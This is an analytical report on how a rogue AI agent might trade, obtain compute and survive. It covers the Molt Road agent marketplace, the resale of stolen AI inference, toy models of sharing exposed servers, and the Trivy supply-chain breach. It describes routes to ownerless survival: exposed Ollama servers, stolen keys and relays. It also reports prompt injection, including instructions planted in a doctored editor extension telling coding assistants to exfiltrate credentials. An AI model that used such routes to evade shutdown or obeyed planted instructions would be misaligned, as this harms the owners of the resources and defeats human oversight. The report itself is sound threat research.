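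Cheating is a more serious obstacle. B would be buying in a market full of scammers, and METR found agents significantly weaker at strategic judgement and at modelling adversaries than at work that is easy to check. B can test a password immediately, but would find it much harder to judge whether the seller is honest. A dishonest broker who suspected that B was an AI could also try a kind of fraud that does not work on people, hiding instructions in a message that might trick B into handing over its wallet.

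Neither agent could go to the police, but neither can human criminals, who rely on escrow, arbitration and reputation instead. An agent could in principle use all three, and it could argue its case to a forum moderator entirely in writing. But these remedies only help an agent that stays running. If the freight company wipes the server after A has delivered the foothold and before the buyer releases the payment, the money may arrive in a wallet whose key no longer exists. Reputation takes months to build, and staying on machines was among the weakest skills in the institute's 2025 tests. Copies on several machines would help, as long as they shared the wallet key and didn't spend the same money twice.

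An agent that did survive would still be a newcomer, outside the private partnerships and limited to the open markets. If rippers began using agents to open hundreds of seller accounts, forums would probably demand larger deposits. A deposit like the $5,000 that RansomHub charged would exclude an agent whose only income was from $10 sales.

The 2026 tests suggest that an agent can obtain compute more easily than previously thought, which weakens one obstacle to trade but also one reason for it. Human criminals specialise because few are good at both breaking in and extortion. Two copies of the same model have the same skills, so B gains little from buying a break-in it could carry out itself. It gains more when A is somewhere B cannot reach, or when A got in through a flaw that the system's owner has since fixed.

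Even a successful sale may do little for B, because Russian Market has plenty of password bundles from other sellers that B could have bought instead. So when the goods are common, A's sale adds almost nothing to *r*. Many agents selling at once could still lower prices for every buyer, human or not. A single agent's sale would matter most if it supplied something scarce, such as the only working foothold in a company B was trying to enter.

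## Molt Road, a marketplace built for AI agents

If human criminals would not deal with an ownerless agent, the agent might turn to a market designed for software. A developer put one online at the end of January 2026, calling it first Open Road and then Molt Road. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running an AI agent on one's own computer, had just become popular, and Moltbook, a social network for such agents, had opened on 28 January. The fullest account of the site is *Molt Road and the Automation of Underground Marketplaces* (2026) by Lucie Cardiet, a threat researcher at the security company Vectra AI. Cardiet reports that the creator described the site as "Silk Road but for agents". Silk Road was the first modern darknet marketplace and made escrow and seller ratings standard in illegal online trade.

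### From black market to game

People could watch Molt Road, but only agents could take part. Agents joined through its programming interface, which let software use the site without a web page. They could post listings, buy from one another, build a reputation and answer bounties, which are rewards for supplying a particular item. The site held payments in escrow.

Molt Road's early categories were substances, contraband, services, weapons and documents. Sellers offered leaked training data, forged API credentials (keys to online services), and collections of prompts for getting round a model's safety rules. Some listings were useful only to AI agents, such as a service that wiped an agent's memory. One bounty was for the weights of an unrestricted model. Daily quests encouraged agents to complete sales and try the riskier categories.

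In the first days of February, the site showed dozens of agents, live bounties and recorded trades. By 4 February, the creator had renamed the categories to services, consulting, development, content and other, and the listings and bounties were gone.

Trades had been in credits that the site described as fake, and the site presented its listings as roleplay. Within days, the creator publicly discussed real payment and said that future transactions would need "skin in the game". The site began to handle tokens that agents could deposit and withdraw.

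On 8 February, a post on Moltbook reported a serious fault in Molt Road's withdrawals. Molt Road reportedly recorded deposits correctly, but its accounts could show a withdrawal as failed even though the tokens had left its treasury. An agent with 100 tokens might withdraw them, still have a balance of 100, and then withdraw another 100 that belonged to other agents. The person or agent behind the post claimed to have contacted the team, heard nothing, and moved the remaining funds to stop anyone else from taking them. Molt Road had not confirmed the fault when Cardiet wrote about it, and the losses appeared small. If the report was accurate, traders had to trust a stranger with their money, which escrow is meant to prevent.

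On 9 February the creator released a new version, a game about collecting underground goods, with no tokens, wallets or real payment. Suppliers dropped new items every 15 minutes, and agents traded them for credits that had no use outside the game, rising through ranks modelled on a criminal hierarchy. Cardiet last updated her account on 10 February, and there seems to be no later published report of what happened to the site.

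### What the evidence supports

Hudson Rock's *The Autonomous Adversary*, published on 1 February 2026, presented Molt Road as a black market for autonomous agents. Hudson Rock, a company that collects data on stolen passwords, wrote that agents were trading bulk access to corporate networks, add-ons containing malware, and exploits for flaws unknown to software makers, and that they were buying these exploits with ransomware proceeds. Its evidence was a screenshot of the listings, taken on the day it reported the site. It did not document a completed sale or identify an agent that had carried out a ransomware attack.

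Hudson Rock's longer account of a self-funding criminal agent is explicitly imaginary. In it, the agent collects or buys bundles of stolen passwords, extorts a company, and spends the ransom on the dark web. The agent would be using markets that people already run, so it wouldn't need Molt Road.

Cardiet more modestly calls the site "a prototype". She thinks it matters because one developer built in under a week what had once required forums, moderators and escrow operators. The evidence supports that claim, at least for the website. It doesn't establish her further claim that agents negotiate and complete deals in place of people, because a recorded trade in fake credits requires only two accounts and a database entry. Vectra sells software for detecting the kind of activity she warns about.

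Neither account shows that anyone traded a real stolen credential on Molt Road. The closest thing was the listing for forged API credentials, but online services normally accept only keys they have issued, so these were more likely useless imitations than stolen keys. Nobody has published a test of the goods, though, and someone could have traded a working password unnoticed in the first few days.

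### Who was trading

Nobody has published data on who owned Molt Road's agents, but there is good evidence about who owned those on Moltbook, where Molt Road advertised. The cloud security company Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that the code Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser contained a database key, which gave anyone full access to the platform's data. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per person. Anyone could register huge numbers of agents with a short program, and people could post as agents because Moltbook had no way of checking. Wiz concluded that the network was largely "humans operating fleets of bots".

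The ratio shows who registered the accounts, but not who wrote the posts. An owner could set up an agent and leave it running. *Form Without Function* (2026) explains that OpenClaw agents with the Moltbook add-on fetched a file of instructions from the site every 30 minutes and followed it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting, without a person having to approve each comment. *When Agents Talk* (2026) calls this "delegated agency", because people write the files that determine what an agent believes and how it communicates, and the software carries them out.

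Zenity Labs, a security research group, showed that many of the agents on Moltbook were real programs that acted on what they read. Its researchers used only Moltbook's intended features to get more than 1,000 separate agent installations in over 70 countries to contact them in under a week. Their request was harmless, but an attacker could have asked for much more. The researchers found no evidence of large-scale autonomous collaboration and noted that one human operator could easily direct many agents.

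Molt Road had a few dozen agents, about as many as the average Moltbook owner had, so one person could have run the agents on both sides of every trade. Even if the agents chose their own trades, their owners could presumably still switch them off, so they would not be rogue agents. Their trading is weak evidence of how an agent would manage without anyone to set up its account or pay its bills.

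### An identity that is expensive to abandon

Molt Road copied its escrow and reputation systems from criminal forums. Reputation is harder to establish between software agents, because an agent can abandon a bad name and open another account in seconds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a record of past conduct is useful only if identities persist.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the choice that a seller with a good reputation faces. It can carry on honestly, or take whatever customers have entrusted to it and start again. In simplified form, cheating pays when

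*G* > (*V* − *V*₀) + *κ* + *S*

where *G* is what the seller can take at once, *V* is the value of carrying on honestly, *V*₀ is the value of starting again with a damaged or empty record, *κ* is the direct cost of getting back into business, and *S* is any deposit the seller would forfeit.

Suppose agent A holds $300 of its customers' money. If it traded honestly, it would earn another $500. If it kept the money, it could open a new account for $1 and earn $400, because ratings recover quickly. Cheating would gain A $300 and lose it $101, so it cheats. If A also had a $250 deposit at risk, cheating would lose it $351, and it would be better off staying honest.

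A better reputation does not always make a seller safer to deal with. It raises *V*, which gives the seller more to lose, but it also raises *G*, because customers trust the seller with more money. Escrow reduces *G* by withholding payment until delivery. Deposits raise *S*, but they also make honest trading more expensive, which Gatta and colleagues note can affect how hard honest sellers work.

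Sellers can also use cheap accounts to review themselves. ERC-8004, a standard for public blockchain registers where agents can list themselves and receive ratings, went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, around the time Molt Road appeared. Anyone can register without an operator's permission. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May. The rules prevent owners from rating their own agents, but owners can get round this by using another account.

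| Blockchain | Agents with a valid registration and a service to offer | Median cost of posting a review | Reviewers who appeared to be coordinated fake accounts | Rated agents left with no valid reviews after removing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 3% | $0.055 | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 4% | $0.0042 | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 15% | $0.0027 | 90.6% | 86.8% |

At these prices, a thousand fake reviews would cost $55 on Ethereum and less than $3 on Base, so the reviews on these registers are almost useless to a buyer.

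Molt Road recorded reputation, but Cardiet's account mentions no deposit, identity check or other barrier that would have stopped a seller from starting again with a new account. On Moltbook, reputation could also be stolen. Wiz found login tokens for every agent, including one with a score above 500,000, which an attacker could have used to exploit the reputation of another account.

The markets a rogue agent could join without an ownership check are also the ones where a good reputation is easiest to fake, so the agent's own good record would persuade few buyers. Tying each account to a verified person would fix this but also shut the agent out.

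Researchers are looking for ways to make ratings reliable without checking who owns an account. *Anduin* (2026) proposes a rating system based on agents' past payments on a blockchain, which would make a fake record expensive to build. *AgentValve* (2026) limits how much trust honest agents extend to a group of accounts, so adding fake accounts to the group doesn't increase that trust. Under either system, a newly escaped agent with no payment history and nobody to vouch for it would probably be trusted very little at first.

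### Proof that the goods arrived

Escrow also needs a rule for deciding when to pay the seller. In ERC-8183, a proposed standard for escrow between agents, the buyer deposits the money, the seller submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether to release or refund the payment. Both sides must also trust the evaluator, whose fee may be far larger than the payment. *Anduin* notes that many agent payments are worth less than a cent.

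Cryptography can settle some questions without an evaluator. A signed record could show that a seller sent a file of 500 passwords at noon, but not whether any of them still worked. In *ADRP*, a proposal for handling disputes between agents, Stone (2026) argues that earlier designs wrongly treated a valid cryptographic proof as proof that the seller had met the contract.

Stolen passwords are especially hard to sell through escrow. An evaluator that tests a password could keep it, and the login may alert the owner. A buyer that tests it could use it and then claim that it failed. Buying in small batches would limit each side's losses, but the seller could still sell the same passwords to others.

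Moltlaunch, another marketplace for agents, lets the buyer decide whether to release payment but sets a deadline. According to its *How escrow works*, the seller receives the money when the buyer approves the work, when an administrator settles a dispute in the seller's favour, or when 24 hours have passed since delivery without a response. The deadline protects sellers from buyers who disappear, but it would be a problem for a rogue agent whose server was shut down before it could respond, because the seller would be paid even if the goods were worthless.

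Molt Road had escrow, but Cardiet does not describe how the site verified delivery. Verification hardly mattered while the goods were imaginary and the credits fake, but it would have become urgent once the site accepted real money.

### Somebody to settle disputes

A commenter on the site Clawnews noticed the same gap at the time, asking who would decide the outcome if an agent delivered code that worked but was inefficient. Cardiet quotes the question but does not answer it, and nothing in her account suggests that Molt Road had a dispute process.

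Marketplaces that handle real payments have mostly kept a person in charge of disputes. Agoragentic's *Marketplace Terms* allow the AI model Claude to review the evidence, but only to advise. Payments follow preset rules or a human administrator's decision. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends naming arbitrators and allowing time to cancel large commitments, but warns that these remedies work only at human speed. An agent that can make hundreds of purchases an hour could therefore lose all its money before anyone reads its first complaint.

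Stone's proposal would give agents a common procedure for contesting a transaction, but in September 2026 it was still a single-author draft. Someone would also have to enforce the result, and a ban, the usual penalty on forums, would have little effect on an agent.

### Where real goods did circulate

Real credentials and malware circulated among OpenClaw's users by simpler routes than a marketplace. Wiz found OpenAI API keys in plain text in some of Moltbook's private messages. The users who shared them thought the messages were private, but anyone who found the exposed database could have copied the keys. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* reports that researchers also found malware in hundreds of the add-ons that users could install to give OpenClaw agents new abilities.

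The keys and the malware did not need Molt Road's escrow or ratings to spread. Its creator had built those features in less than a week, but a rogue agent shopping there would also have needed a seller with a real stolen password and a reason to hand it over, and nobody has reported finding such a seller.

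## Stolen AI access, resold or shared

A rogue agent could have used the OpenAI keys in Moltbook's private messages to pay for inference, the computing that runs a model. An agent needs inference for every decision, but the model can run on someone else's computer while the program that carries out its commands runs on almost any cheap machine. Model servers tend to keep no memory between requests. As Zenity Labs explains, the client sends the agent's instructions, its tools and the conversation so far with each request. An agent that loses one server can therefore send the same text to another and carry on, though perhaps with a different model making its decisions.

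Criminals already steal AI inference on a large scale. Sysdig, a cloud security company, named the practice "LLMjacking" in May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) describes early cases in which thieves copied cloud credentials from compromised systems, checked which AI services the victims had enabled and tried to run models at the victims' expense. By early 2026 criminals were reselling the access, and Morin argues that buyers therefore no longer need any technical skill.

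### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes one such business. The authors' employer, Pillar Security, set up a decoy that imitated badly configured AI servers. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the decoy logged about 35,000 attack sessions, some of which Cohen and Fogel traced to a website called silver.inc.

The business began with scans for exposed AI servers. Many organisations run open models on their own hardware with free programs such as Ollama, which requires no password by default and listens on a well-known port. Anyone can find the servers that are reachable from the internet on Shodan or Censys, search engines for connected devices. A machine tied to silver.inc tested the servers that a public scan had found, on average two to eight hours after the scan. It tried placeholder keys that developers often forget to replace, listed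 the available models and checked the quality of their answers.

Silver.inc then sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40–60% below the usual price. Its operator advertised on Discord and Telegram, took cryptocurrency and PayPal, and used a Dutch "bulletproof" host, meaning one that tolerates abuse. Customers did not need to know whose computer was handling their requests.

Pillar's figures are slightly inconsistent. Cohen and Fogel give an average of 972 attacks a day, which implies that the decoy collected its 35,000 sessions in 36 days. A longer version of the report gives the same average but says that the decoy ran for 40 days, which would have produced about 38,900 sessions. Rounding can't explain the gap, but the average may cover a shorter period than the whole study. The difference is only 11% and does not affect the main findings.

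The 35,000 sessions came from several groups. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from what Pillar considers a separate campaign, which was looking for servers that connect AI models to files, databases and other tools. The total therefore shows how much attention an open AI server attracts, not how much business silver.inc did.

The two versions also differ on who did the scanning. The shorter one describes the scanner, the validator and the marketplace as three connected parties, while the longer one attributes the whole chain to a single operator known as "Hecker". If Hecker only used public search engines to find targets, no other intruder helped him, and the only help between strangers was the sale of access to customers.

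Pillar linked the testing to the sales through shared infrastructure, but did not report seeing a customer arrive at its decoy. Customers may have reached another decoy. In the SANS Internet Storm Center podcast *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, September 1st, 2026* (Ullrich, 2026), Johannes Ullrich describes a colleague's fake Ollama server, which listed a few unremarkable models. After somebody discovered it, other people connected and asked for models it had never offered. Ullrich's explanation is that the discoverer had advertised the server to clients as something much better, perhaps the latest version of Anthropic's Opus.

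### Accounts, keys and credits

Criminals also sell access to the AI companies' own services. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports discounts of 70–90% on subscriptions. Much of the supply comes from malware that copies API keys and session tokens, which keep a user logged in, from infected computers. Kirk's team at the login company Okta examined data from 5,871 infected machines that somebody released on a Telegram channel in August 2026. The data contained thousands of still-valid session tokens for technology and AI companies and dozens of working API keys.

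*LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that Google's threat analysts found victims of stolen AI access with more than $100,000 of fraudulent charges in a single day, and some whose total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. A reseller called Jet Night offered unlimited use for about $60 a month, which Google believes was possible because it ran on stolen keys.

Because stolen accounts stop working quickly, some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company bans the first account, according to 龙, in *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, a Chinese report of an interview that Google's chief threat analyst gave to the *Financial Times*. This gives buyers some protection, but they still have to trust the seller to keep the promise.

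Not all cheap access is stolen, however. *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (Lenhard, 2026) describes brokers who buy unused AI credits from startups and resell them. Kirk found that a service called Poison Claude was collecting $100 sign-up bonuses from Amazon's cloud business, and a configuration error revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. Many customers may want a model they cannot otherwise get. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of resellers that illegally sells access to leading American models in China. It is therefore hard to tell from the size of the trade how much of the inference goes to criminals, let alone to agents.

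### Attack tools running on other people's models

Some stolen AI access is used for attacks. On 19 and 20 March 2026, three apparently unconnected operators connected AI agents to decoy servers run by Zenity Labs. One used Strix, an agent that searches for security flaws on its own, with instructions to work for at least 2,000 steps without asking permission. The operator aimed it at a real French auction site. Zenity's decoy blocked the attempt, and repeated commands to retry suggest that a person was steering. Another operator connected HexStrike AI, which gives a model control of 150 hacking tools, but did not assign it a target. The third connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with instructions designed to stop the model from refusing work, and then tested it with little more than a greeting.

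All three changed the address to which their program sent its requests, and the one in the Codex case also supplied a placeholder key that the decoy accepted. None of them needed to exploit a software flaw or buy anything.

Sysdig recorded a longer episode in June. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a tool that used an open Ollama server to identify software on a target, match it to known flaws, write exploits and search captured files for passwords. The first session lasted about eight and a half hours, during which the developer kept adding stages and rewriting instructions. The tool also requested commercial models that Ollama does not supply, including one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Clark infers that the developer had built it to work with any provider and had switched it to a free server. Its purpose is unclear because all of its targets were on private networks used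 for practice.

Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes a workflow with five sub-agents that appeared on an exposed server after the workflow's owners had used up their credits with a paid provider. Error logs showed that the owners had set up the hijacked server as a backup, so the switch was apparently automatic. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports the security company Bitsight's finding that stolen keys also power an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums.

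These cases show that an agent can run on inference its operator neither owns nor pays for, and that switching it over can take as little as changing the address it sends requests to. They are not evidence of what a rogue agent would choose to do, because people set up all of these tools.

### The same server, bought or found

Agent B could use an open Ollama server directly by looking up its address, sending a greeting to check that the model answers, and starting work. Or it could pay silver.inc, whose operator has already found the server, and reach it through the website's address.

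B has little reason to pay for access to open servers. Clark cites a count of roughly 175,000 Ollama servers exposed to the internet in more than 130 countries. Many others are also looking for them. Between February and June 2026, more than 1,400 internet addresses probed decoy AI servers run by Zenity Labs, and GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, counted 80,000 requests that mapped exposed AI services. Some scanners repeatedly sent the question of how many states there are in the United States. *How many states are there in the United States?* (Stevens, 2026) suggests that they were looking for models to use, not necessarily to attack.

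Mostly, separate operators are finding the same kind of exposed server. Zenity's three March operators arrived within two days of one another. On a single server, that timing might have looked like a hand-off, but each could have found an open server without the others.

Buying makes more sense when B wants a leading commercial model. In *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, Fishbein scored several routes to inference from 0 to 5. Exposed servers got 5 for the amount of use they allow and 3 for their models' ability, while stolen keys got 1 and 4. The scores are her judgement, but some evidence supports the low score for the amount of use keys allow. She and a colleague extracted 647 keys from files uploaded to VirusTotal, a site for checking suspicious files. About 99.5% no longer worked, and the few that did were all recent.

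Those files were mostly old, however, while the data Kirk examined was fresh and contained many working credentials. B would struggle to find by itself the keys that a seller collects every day, so the sale of those keys would add more to *r*, the number of further intrusions per intrusion, than the sale of an open server's address.

A stolen key can also be shared and resold at the same time without the user knowing. For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, which was then used to generate 100 million tokens of output. According to Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, they had posted it on Chinese forums and in chat groups visited by operators of relays, services that pass customers' requests to a model and return the answers. It was not always clear from the logs whether strangers had used the key directly or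 through a relay operator's paid service, so the same key may have been free to some users and on sale to others.

Liu and colleagues also set up weakly protected relays as decoys. Other operators built them into their own chains, and the decoys handled about 2 billion tokens from 440 Codex sessions. The people running those sessions had chosen only the first relay in the chain and could not see the rest.

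Both routes expose B to whoever controls the server. A relay can read everything that passes through it and change the model's replies, which is a more serious risk for an agent than for a person asking questions because the agent acts on those replies. Liu and colleagues tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones. One paid and eight free relays inserted malicious code into the commands they returned. Seventeen relays touched cloud credentials that the researchers had planted, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet. In 401 of the 440 sessions on the decoys, Codex was already running commands without asking a person first, as a rogue agent would have to.

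Fishbein scanned about 4,500 machines for eleven kinds of AI software. On 14 machines running LocalAI, a program similar to Ollama, she found model names containing "rce", short for "remote code execution", which an earlier automated campaign had left there. Anyone who lists the models on one of these machines can guess that it is possible to run commands there, as well as to use the model. But the campaign appears to have used a freely available scanner, so B could learn the same thing by running that scanner.

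### A toy model of sharing

A simple model gives a rough idea of what determines whether other agents would benefit from knowing about a working key or open server that agent A has found. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

Suppose there is one exposed resource and *N* agents looking for it. Each agent has a constant rate *s* of finding it per day, and the owner closes it at a constant rate *m*. All the agents together find it at rate *Ns*, so the chance that at least one gets there before it closes is

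*Ns* / (*Ns* + *m*)

If each agent finds a given resource at a rate *s* of 0.001 per day, and the resource closes at a rate *m* of 0.05 per day, an undiscovered resource stays open for 20 days on average. A single agent has a 2% chance of finding it before it closes. The chance that at least one agent finds it is 17% with 10 agents and 95% with 1,000.

A larger population does not by itself help any one agent. If agents don't share what they find, each still has about a 2% chance of finding the resource, and about 20 of the 1,000 would find it. If the first finder tells everyone, each agent's chance of learning about it rises to 95%. The formula also assumes that agents search independently, but copies of one model may search so similarly that 1,000 of them explore little more than a few dozen would.

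Using the resource also makes its owner more likely to notice. Suppose each agent using it adds 0.05 a day to the rate at which the owner closes it, perhaps because the bill goes up. With *k* users, the resource lasts 1/(0.05 + 0.05*k*) days on average. An agent-day is one agent using the resource for one day.

| Agents using it | Average days before it closes | Total use, in agent-days |
|---|---|---|
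| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 9 | 2 | 18 |
| 99 | 0.2 | 19.8 |

Going from one user to nine raises total use from 10 to 18 agent-days but cuts the finder's time from 10 days to 2. Total use cannot exceed 20 agent-days, however many agents join.

Whether an agent gains by joining a group that shares depends on the group's size. An agent searching alone has a 2% chance of ten days' use, or about 0.2 days on average. In a group of ten that always share, it has a 17% chance of 1.8 days, or 0.3 on average, so joining is worthwhile. In a group of 1,000, the resource would close about half an hour after the announcement, and the average would fall to 0.02 days.

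Even in the group of ten, the agent that finds the resource does better by keeping it secret. Sharing benefits the finder only if the others return the favour later, which requires some way to remember who shared and exclude those who don't. Agents with no contact can do neither, so the finder would have no selfish reason to tell anyone.

The result changes if extra users do not make closure more likely. The resource would then last 20 days for everyone, and the group of 1,000 would average 19 days each. An exposed Ollama server may be closer to this case than a paid account because, as Clark points out, it has no quota and produces no invoice, so its owner may notice only a busier machine. The limit is the hardware, since many simultaneous users would slow one another down.

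Sharing a capped account divides the remaining money, so ten agents with the key to an account that has $1,000 left can spend $100 each. An account without a cap is closer to the model in the table. The million-dollar bills suggest that owners can be slow to react, so 0.05 per user may be far too high for some accounts. It could be far too low for accounts with an alert set at $50.

### Intruders who throw one another out

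Criminals have fought over hijacked machines for years. Mirai, malware that took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers in 2016, shut down other programs that accepted remote logins on each device, which made it harder for rivals to get in the same way. It also searched the device's memory for competing malware and stopped any it found.

Illegal cryptocurrency mining gives intruders a stronger reason to shut out rivals, because processing power used by one miner is unavailable to another. In 2019 the security company Intezer described how the Pacha Group's software removed other miners from hacked Linux servers. The software also blocked internet addresses used by a competitor, the Rocke Group, so that Rocke's programs could not reach them.

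An intruder may even block others from using the same flaw. In January 2020, analysts at FireEye, then Mandiant's parent company, found an intruder breaking into Citrix network devices through a newly disclosed flaw. The intruder removed other people's mining software and installed a program, NOTROBIN, that blocked further attempts to use the flaw except by those who knew a secret key. Cases like this reduce the number of intrusions, and *r* does not capture that effect because it includes only help.

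People ran all three of these operations. The closest parallel in AI is probably breaking into companies' cloud servers and installing one's own model, a practice mentioned in the Google interview. A large model can fill the memory of a graphics chip, so two intruders who want to run different models on one chip may have to compete for it. If they want the same model, one loaded copy can answer requests from both, as it did for the copies of the worm that Guan and colleagues built. Unrelated agents based on the same open model might therefore have less reason than miners to evict one another, at least until the chip is too busy to serve them all.

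There is less evidence of rivalry among sellers of AI access. Cohen and Fogel linked silver.inc to another service, nexeonai.com, which people had publicly accused of flooding competitors' sites with traffic. Even if the accusation is true, it doesn't show how two intruders would treat each other on the same server.

### What agents could share

The easiest things to share are those that users can copy, such as attack code, the address of an open server, or a signing key that lets its holder issue valid logins, though each use may still alert the owner. Open servers themselves are also fairly easy to share, because they are so common that an intruder who finds one slow can usually move to another. For the same reason, an agent gains little when another agent tells it about one.

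Agents would have more reason to compete for a powerful chip, and to keep quiet about an account with a usage cap or a key to a leading model. These are also the resources that another agent would find hardest to get alone, so agents would have the least reason to share where help would matter most. A human reseller has a reason to share them because each customer pays, and can replace what customers use up.

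However, incidental facilitation doesn't require A to be willing. If a server's owner shuts A down but misses a key that A saved on another machine, A no longer competes for the account, and B can use the key for as long as it works.

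## Trivy, a software project breached twice in early 2026

In late February 2026, somebody stole credentials from the project behind Trivy, Aqua Security's free program that checks software for known security flaws. The maintainers replaced many of the credentials but not all, and three weeks later intruders used the remaining access to send malware to Trivy's users. An account that called itself an autonomous AI agent was active during the first breach, and a human criminal group called TeamPCP appears to have carried out the second. Researchers have not settled who was behind the accounts, so it is unclear whether the agent helped the criminals.

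### The February breach

Trivy's developers keep its code on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software. From October 2025, one of the project's automated GitHub jobs ran code submitted by strangers while it held the project's credentials. BoostSecurity, the security company that published *MegaGame10418* (2026), detected this weakness with its scanner on 29 November 2025.

Shortly after midnight UTC on 27 February, an account named MegaGame10418 submitted a change to Trivy, which triggered the job, and withdrew it a minute later. BoostSecurity thinks the account had received the stolen credentials within about nine minutes. The credentials included the access token of aqua-bot, a service account that Aqua's automated programs used. *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026) reports that at least 33 automated jobs across Aqua's projects relied on that token.

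About five hours after the theft, another account, hackerbot-claw, began attacking other projects. It described itself as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5", a model made by Anthropic. *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* (Robert, 2026) lists seven projects it targeted, and researchers confirmed that it ran its own code in at least four. One project used Claude to review submissions. The account tried to plant instructions for Claude, which recognised the attempt and refused. On 28 February, hackerbot-claw submitted its change to Trivy, 27 hours after MegaGame10418 did.

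Meanwhile somebody used the stolen access to publish two doctored versions of Trivy's extension for a code editor. Both contained instructions for any of five AI coding assistants on the user's computer to search the computer for credentials and send them out. The versions were available for about 34 hours, but nobody has published how many people installed them. Early on 1 March a script also deleted years of Trivy releases, and an empty project replaced the real one. The maintainers restored Trivy that evening, announced the breach and replaced the credentials they knew the intruder had taken.

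### The credentials that survived

Proulx, who works for BoostSecurity, wrote on 20 March that the maintainers had never replaced aqua-bot's token. He corrected this after another researcher, Adnan Khan, pointed to a scheduled job that depended on the token. The job failed six times in a row from 28 February and began working again on the evening of 1 March, which suggests that a new token had replaced the old one.

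The failures show when the old token stopped working, but not who cancelled it. hackerbot-claw left a message claiming that it had obtained the token and cancelled it as a "white hat", or well-meaning hacker. Even if that were true, somebody still deleted Trivy's releases 18 hours after the first failure, so the intruder probably had at least one other working credential.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) supports that explanation. It acknowledges that the replacement of credentials on 1 March was "not fully comprehensive" and left the intruder with some that still worked. *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026), by the security company CloudSEK, adds that activity continued after 1 March through another user's token, which appeared again in the attack on 19 March. The maintainers had also not cancelled all the credentials at the same time. CloudSEK infers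 that this might have let the intruder use a surviving account to read the new credentials as the maintainers created them.

Cleaning up gets harder as the number of stolen credentials grows. Suppose an intruder has 20 credentials and the team has a 95% chance of replacing each one. The chance that it replaces them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the intruder keeps at least one about 64% of the time. The intruder has access until the last stolen credential stops working.

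Robert (2026) later argued that a botched replacement is worse than none, because users believed for 18 days that Aqua had contained the breach. That is probably too strong, since the maintainers did remove some of the intruder's access, but the announcement gave users no reason to prepare for a second attack.

### The March attack

*Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (ramimac, 2026) points out that a change made by aqua-bot's account on 16 March suggests the intruder was already using the account three days before the attack. At 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the intruder began publishing a poisoned version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of trivy-action to malicious code. More than 10,000 automated workflows on GitHub referred to trivy-action, which runs Trivy inside other projects' automated jobs.

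The malware copied passwords, cloud keys and cryptocurrency wallets, then ran the usual scan so that users saw the results they expected. The poisoned version of Trivy was available for a little over three hours, and the poisoned component for about twelve. On 22 March the intruder returned, published two more malicious versions elsewhere and made some of Aqua's internal projects public. The same day, a service account that nobody had thought was compromised was used on 43 projects in another organisation.

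Sophos' *Vect and TeamPCP partner for ransomware campaigns* (2026) traces how TeamPCP used the stolen credentials. On 23 March, TeamPCP used some of them to poison tools made by Checkmarx, another security company, and later reached the password manager Bitwarden's command-line program through Checkmarx. On 24 March, it published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many AI models and has about 96 million downloads a month. The Trivy scan that LiteLLM ran on its own code had access to the project's publishing credentials. But CloudSEK notes that nobody has published the record of the specific scan, stolen token and login that would complete the link between the Trivy and LiteLLM breaches.

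According to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), by early April Mandiant had counted more than 1,000 affected company cloud environments, and the European Union's computer emergency team had confirmed a breach at the European Commission. The Trivy breach therefore led to far more than one further intrusion. The value of *r*, the average number of further intrusions per intrusion, is much less certain, because most victims at the end of the chain are not known to have led to any others. The chain is poor evidence of help between strangers, because TeamPCP was mostly using credentials it had stolen itself.

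### Who was behind the accounts

Trivy's lead maintainer initially thought that MegaGame10418 and hackerbot-claw were probably the same attacker. According to Robert, the maintainers relied on the country the requests came from, the software that sent them and a fingerprint of the access token. None of these is conclusive. An intruder can route traffic through another country, and a matching token fingerprint shows only that the same token was used, perhaps by two people.

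StepSecurity (2026), a company that monitors GitHub jobs, blamed hackerbot-claw for the theft. Aqua later reached a different view. Its post-mortem, quoted in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac, 2026), found that hackerbot-claw's software and behaviour "are different than the other events inspected". Rami McCarthy, the Wiz researcher who writes as ramimac, names MegaGame10418 as the thief and rates the popular claim that hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy as false.

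The tools also suggest two operators, though only weakly, since one person can use two accounts and two sets of tools. hackerbot-claw fetched the same script from its own web address in each attack, while MegaGame10418 used a different script built on a published technique. MegaGame10418 had also tried a similar attack on a test project at the software company New Relic in January, weeks before anyone registered the hackerbot-claw account.

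The best evidence linking hackerbot-claw to the stolen token comes from Proulx. On 28 February, aqua-bot created branches (separate working copies of Trivy's code) named with a robot and a lobster emoji. hackerbot-claw had used the same name in its own submissions. Unless somebody was imitating it, hackerbot-claw's operator had probably gained control of aqua-bot. The operator could have done this without MegaGame10418's help if the weakness was still open when hackerbot-claw submitted its change.

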